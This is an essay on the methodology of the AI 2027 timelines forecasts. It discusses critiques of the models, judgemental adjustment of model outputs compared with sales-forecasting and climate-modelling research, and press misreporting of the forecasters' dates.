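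Lifland replied that the curve had informed the ranges and that he strongly favoured adjusting parameters by judgement. He gave the example of the curve's maximum score, which the authors had guessed. When titotal fitted the maximum to the data instead, the curve had almost levelled off at about 0.5. METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0, so the guess was clearly more sensible than the automatic fit.

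Some commenters thought the problem was more fundamental. One argued that if forecasters pick a function that is very sensitive to its parameters, and then pick the parameters that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. This commenter still gave some weight to the authors' intuitions, because the authors had a good record, but objected to treating those intuitions as extrapolations. Another saw the models as a check that the scenario did not contradict reasonable assumptions, and doubted that anyone on the team had got their beliefs from the models.

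Lifland partly agreed. He had tried not to tune the parameters to fit his existing beliefs but thought he had probably done so to some extent. He also accepted that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts, but pointed out that the modelling had changed both his forecast and Kokotajlo's.

The results surprised the forecasters, so the models did more than restate the forecasters' beliefs. They worked out unforeseen consequences of the forecasters' assumptions. But the surprise was partly due to mistakes. In April 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median earlier after seeing the two models' results, when the models still had the bug and did not account for diminishing returns.

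The models had less effect on the scenario. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that the team had put its forecast of computing power more or less directly into the scenario and had used the takeoff forecast to space out the milestones. The 2027 date, by contrast, was Kokotajlo's old median, which rested partly on a crude early version of benchmarks-and-gaps. He has said that the team would have rewritten the scenario if they had concluded from the finished model that 2027 was implausible.

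Titotal's critique therefore weakens one argument for the scenario's date but does not affect Kokotajlo's other reasons for choosing it, such as the gains he expected from training AI on longer tasks. Readers could not easily have known that the date also rested on these other reasons. One commenter reported that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the story had not come from the models. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that their timelines forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

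### Is a flawed model better than none?

Titotal objected most strongly to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them" and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, saying it would probably be just as shaky and would encourage overconfidence.

The authors answered that their model was the "least bad" available and that combining models with intuition beats intuition alone. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. That person might estimate a 10% chance that AGI arrives during the course and decide to go anyway. Someone who refuses to give a number and ignores AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away.

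A writer who works on AI governance added that there may be no plan that holds up under every timeline. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state-level policy work, while someone who expects it in 30 years might do better to build expertise first. A compromise between the two could turn out badly under either timeline.

These are good arguments for having a probability, but they don't show that this model improved anyone's. Even if it is the least bad model, it could still be poor, because the others may be very bad. The AI Futures Project noted that correcting mistaken parameters in an influential earlier model by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, would move its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. That shift is several times as large as the one from correcting the group's own model, and in the opposite direction.

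Whether such errors matter depends on the decision. A student who would skip law school if AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by some date may make the same choice whether the model gives 55% or 30%. A 27-month error matters much more to a funder choosing between projects that would produce results in 2027 and those that would do so in 2030.

### Does the all-things-considered forecast escape?

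Titotal left the all-things-considered forecast out of the critique because the authors had published almost nothing about how they arrived at it. Lifland's 2030 median avoided criticism mainly because he did not explain his adjustment in any detail until January 2026.

Lifland's own forecast held up well against the corrections. He had suspected that his models' dates were too early, and the corrections moved the medians later, to between February 2029 and March 2030, close to the 2030 he had given all along. In December 2025 the group wrote that his allowance for factors outside the models, which he had expected to point mostly towards longer timelines, "in aggregate has been right thus far".

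No superhuman coder had arrived by then, so the group could compare the 2030 forecast only with its later beliefs. Its members had revised their models, and Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Within a year those beliefs had changed again. The November 2026 forecast puts even the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If it is right, the original medians of 2027 and 2028 will prove more accurate than 2030 despite the bugs, which will have happened to offset some other error in the models.

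If a forecaster has added time for unknown errors and critics then find some, the added time already covers at least part of the correction. Adding the full correction to his forecast would count that part twice.

But finding errors can also be a reason to expect more of them. Suppose a forecaster thinks his model is equally likely to contain 6 or 30 months of errors, all of which make its date too early. For his own forecast, he adds an allowance of 18 months, the average, to the model's date. Critics then find 15 months of errors, which rules out the smaller total and leaves another 15 months to be found. His new forecast should be 30 months later than the model's original date, a year later than his previous forecast. If he had been sure that the errors came to exactly 18 months, only three would be left and his forecast would not change. In both cases, the forecast moves by less than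 15 months because the allowance shrinks.

The May corrections moved benchmarks-and-gaps, the model Lifland trusted more, by 15 months, but his own forecast moved further. The AI Futures Project's record shows that his AGI median went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, "based on corrections to our timelines model and downlift", where downlift means AI tools making programmers slower.

If he still put AGI a year after the superhuman coder, as he had in April, his median for the coder was 2032, and his allowance on top of benchmarks-and-gaps had grown from about 18 months to about 27. Downlift may explain the whole increase, or the errors may have been worse than he expected, which would justify trusting the model less. He may also have counted some of the errors twice. He has not published how much of the original allowance was for mistakes and how much was for factors the models left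 out, so nobody else can tell which explanation is right.

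## Does it help to adjust a model by judgement and publish both numbers?

Nobody can score Lifland's adjustments yet, because the AI he was forecasting has not arrived. But many companies routinely adjust computer forecasts of their sales, and researchers have compared thousands of those adjustments with actual sales.

### Adjusted sales forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Three manufacturers, of medicines, food and cleaning products, forecast monthly, and a national retailer forecast weekly. In each company, software projected a product's sales from its past sales. Staff from departments such as marketing and production then met to review the forecasts, and changed some of them to allow for things like a coming promotion. The paper compares the forecasts before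 and after these changes with actual sales.

At the three manufacturers, the changes made forecasts slightly more accurate on average. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that they cut average error by 3.6 percentage points. That figure combines a large gain from lowering forecasts with a loss from raising them. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same data, gives these errors for the manufacturers.

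| Staff's change | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the forecast | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Raised the forecast | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |

The median error fell even when staff raised a forecast, so a minority of very bad changes must have pushed the average up. If the companies had banned upward changes, the average improvement across all the forecasts that staff changed would have been about nine points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin calculate an improvement of over 20 points, but they average over the lowered forecasts alone.

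Large changes improved accuracy more than small ones, which often reduced it. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast by more than the median amount, they were right about the direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large changes only when they have a very good reason, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Forecasters seemed to make some of the small changes to show that they were doing their job.

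An adjustment improves a forecast if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as big as it should have been. If the software forecasts 600 units and the company sells 700, any figure between 600 and 800 is better than the software's. A change in the wrong direction always makes the forecast worse, and more than a third of the manufacturers' upward changes went the wrong way. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They also looked for evidence that promotions had worked later than expected, and found none.

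The finding about direction is hard to apply to AI. A sales team hopes for high sales, but a forecaster who fears AI might hope for a late date and also be drawn to an early one because it would make his warnings more urgent. The explanation for the finding about size applies better. In the experiments that Fildes and colleagues review, adjustments tend to help when the forecaster has reliable information about something the model omits. Without such information, people still adjust, because they see patterns in random movements. In one experiment, they kept adjusting even when a display showed that their changes were costing them money.

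Lifland identifies a specific omission from his takeoff model, automated hardware research. His allowance for unknown mistakes is much vaguer, so it is closer to the kind of adjustment that did badly in these experiments. But that allowance proved justified in 2025, when critics found mistakes that had made his models' dates too early.

When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff often wanted a figure that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops would not run out of stock, rather than a prediction of the most likely sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 as their forecast, and other managers could easily have taken that for the expected sales.

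### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have long compared experts with formulas that combine the same kinds of information. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of this kind about human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

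These results favour a good formula over unaided judgement, but they don't directly test what Lifland does, which is to adjust a formula's answer after seeing it. The formulas also had an advantage that no timelines model has, because a formula for predicting whether patients will relapse can be based on many earlier patients whose outcomes are known. There are no past cases of automated coding to use in the same way, and several of the AI Futures Project's most important parameters are guesses. Much of what goes into its model is therefore the kind of expert judgement that did worse in these studies.

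### Why a good record may not help

The sales forecasts looked only one week or one month ahead, and there were enough of them for the researchers to average out luck. A forecast of when AI will automate coding can be checked against only one outcome, perhaps years later. When the manufacturers' staff lowered a forecast, the change was clearly worthwhile on average, but it was in the wrong direction 28% of the time. A single result could therefore easily mislead us about whether adjusting by judgement helps.

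Quick feedback doesn't guarantee that forecasters learn, either. After the manufacturers' staff changed a forecast in the wrong direction, 33% of their changes in the next period were also in the wrong direction, about the same as their overall rate of 32%.

Near-term forecasts about AI can be scored too. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, predicted AI progress up to the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench (1.1 against an actual 1.13) and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%), but much too low for a test of cybersecurity skills (62% against 82%).

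Accuracy on one-year forecasts of test results doesn't show whose long-range forecast to trust. Those who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test results while disagreeing by decades about what those results mean for real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for much longer timelines. They disagree about how test results translate into real-world effects.

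### Two ways of doubting a climate model

For decades, climate scientists have had to publish long-range model results alongside their doubts about them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried two ways of doing this.

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, in 2013, kept the models' range but attached a lower probability to it. For the scenario with the highest emissions, the 5–95% range of the models' results was 2.6 to 4.8°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with 1986–2005. That range covers 90% of the model results, but the IPCC called it only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. So the chance that warming would fall outside the range could be as high as a third, instead of the tenth implied by the models' results alone. The IPCC was allowing for uncertainties that the spread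 of the models didn't capture. Models built by different groups share methods and assumptions, so they can all be wrong in the same way.

Kokotajlo did something similar in December 2025 when he kept his model's median but widened the distribution. This is an honest way to show the model's limits and is easy to explain, but keeping the median is a problem if there is reason to think the models are wrong in a particular direction.

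The IPCC had such a reason by its Sixth Assessment Report in 2021, because some of the newest models simulated more warming than the evidence supported. For its main temperature projections, the report therefore combined the models' results with observations of past warming and a separate assessment of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, instead of using the raw range. For the highest-emissions scenario, this gave a range of 3.3 to 5.7°C, now compared with 1850–1900. The report called this range "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90%.

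In the Sixth Report, the IPCC made much of the correction before calculating the range, so it no longer needed to discount the range afterwards. The AI Futures Project did something similar in November 2026, when it discarded the model runs that didn't match METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. The IPCC could check its models against more than a century of temperature records, but the AI Futures Project was relying on one recent estimate, part of which was a guess.

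### Outputs and beliefs in AI forecasts

AI forecasters have no common practice for reporting the two numbers. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, and gave a median arrival date of about 2050. Cotra wrote in 2022 that the results had roughly matched her all-things-considered view when she published them. By then her median had moved to about 2040, so a reader who still took the report's date as her view would have been about ten years off.

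GATE, a model that Epoch released in 2025, predicts AGI in 2034 when its parameters are set to their medians, according to the AI Futures Project. Erdil was the lead author of the GATE paper, but his own median for full automation was still 2040 in November 2026, according to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. AGI and full automation may not be the same milestone, but it would clearly be a mistake to quote 2034 as Erdil's forecast.

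The AI Futures Project's December 2025 announcement is the clearest example of publishing both numbers. Lifland shows the model's output under his parameters next to his own forecast, explains the main adjustments, and links to a supplement with every adjustment he considered. A reader who disagrees with an adjustment can see roughly what to undo.

The survey that Epoch AI analysed asked only for final answers, which made its biggest miss hard to explain. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the given figure, and the same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion. The outdated figure can therefore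 account for about 40% of the shortfall, and the rest came from expecting too little growth.

The respondents may have underestimated the existing trend, or they may have known the trend and expected it to slow down. Epoch AI had only 33 written explanations to judge from, and 22 were too vague even to show which kind of revenue the person had in mind. If the survey had asked for a simple extrapolation as well as a final answer, the difference between the two would have shown how much people had adjusted the trend downward.

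The companies in the sales study had the same problem. In a separate survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Fildes and Goodwin recommend writing down a reason for every change and reviewing it after a large error. The best argument for publishing a model's output next to the forecaster's own view is probably that someone can later find out which of the two was wrong, and why, even if the public doesn't understand the difference.

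### What newspapers did with the numbers

The public often won't understand the two numbers, judging by the newspapers that compared the *AI 2027* team's old modal year with the date its new model gave with median parameters. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had made this comparison and had implied that the new date was Kokotajlo's view, when the model's website opened with Lifland's parameters.

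The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* supports the first complaint. The article correctly reports that the group had thought 2027 the most likely year for automated coding, with superintelligence to follow later that year. It then gives 2034 as the "revised prediction" for superintelligence, without mentioning that this is a different kind of statistic. It also puts the delay at about three years, which doesn't fit a move from 2027 to 2034.

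Comparing medians for AGI is fairer. The table uses the group's own record and, like the group, treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| The article's dates for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

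"About three years" was a good description of how far the two men's views had moved, even though the article's own dates implied seven.

The second complaint fits this article less well. The article attributes 2034 to the group's modelling and separately reports Kokotajlo's own date as "around 2030", though it never mentions Lifland. It quotes Kokotajlo's remark that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", from which a careful reader could have inferred that 2027 was the wrong starting point. But The Independent also published a short bullet-point version that omits this remark and simply says the project "predicted" superintelligence by 2027.

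The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not shown the comparable figures prominently. Its December announcement was confusing in other ways too. The project gave late 2030 as the model's median for the Automated Coder with Lifland's parameters, but wrote that the new model "predicts 2032" when comparing the old and new models' dates for the superhuman coder. A journalist on a deadline had to notice that these dates were for different milestones and that neither was Kokotajlo's forecast.

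The website had stated whose parameters it was using, in an explanation at the top left, but the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's because the newspapers were writing about him. The change was sensible, though it only brings the displayed date closer to his view. That date is still a model's output, which he may adjust. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's post, a team member said they had emailed every publication. Only one replied, denying that its article contained any mistake.

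### The year in the title

The connection the newspapers made with 2027 came from the group, which had put the year in the title. One critic on an online forum pointed out that the year was earlier than both Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's. The critic would have chosen 2029 or 2030, and found picking the most likely year "a bit disingenuous".

One of Kokotajlo's co-authors replied that using the mode was fine if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors were open about it. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. His median had been 2027 when the writing began. The co-author conceded that pushing for a date between their views would probably have been reasonable.

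Another commenter defended the early date by comparing the scenario to a project plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months but, when asked to list the steps, describe a plan that takes four. The other two months are for delays that are individually unlikely. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 20% chance of a six-month delay. At every step the most likely outcome is no delay, but the chance of no delay at all is only about 11%, and the median total delay is a year. A story that always follows the most likely next step therefore tends to finish early.

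This is a good reason for events in a detailed scenario to happen earlier than its authors' median forecasts, but a weaker one for putting the resulting year in the title, where most people will take it for a prediction. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the big questions, including timelines, though "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode". He expected much less of the details, and thought the specific goals that the scenario gives its AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Readers can see that a story's details are invented, but they have less reason to suspect that its date is only one author's most likely year.

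The critic also worried that if 2027 passed without superintelligence, people would dismiss the authors and miss their warning. Others answered that it is prudent to warn about a serious danger that could come sooner than people expect, even if the chance of that is less than 50%. Both points are reasonable, and a subtitle with the median dates would have partly addressed both.

Even writers who know the subject well make this simplification. In November 2026, Patel reported that Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Four paragraphs later, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". The first statement is consistent with a median as late as the end of 2028, but the second implies 2027.
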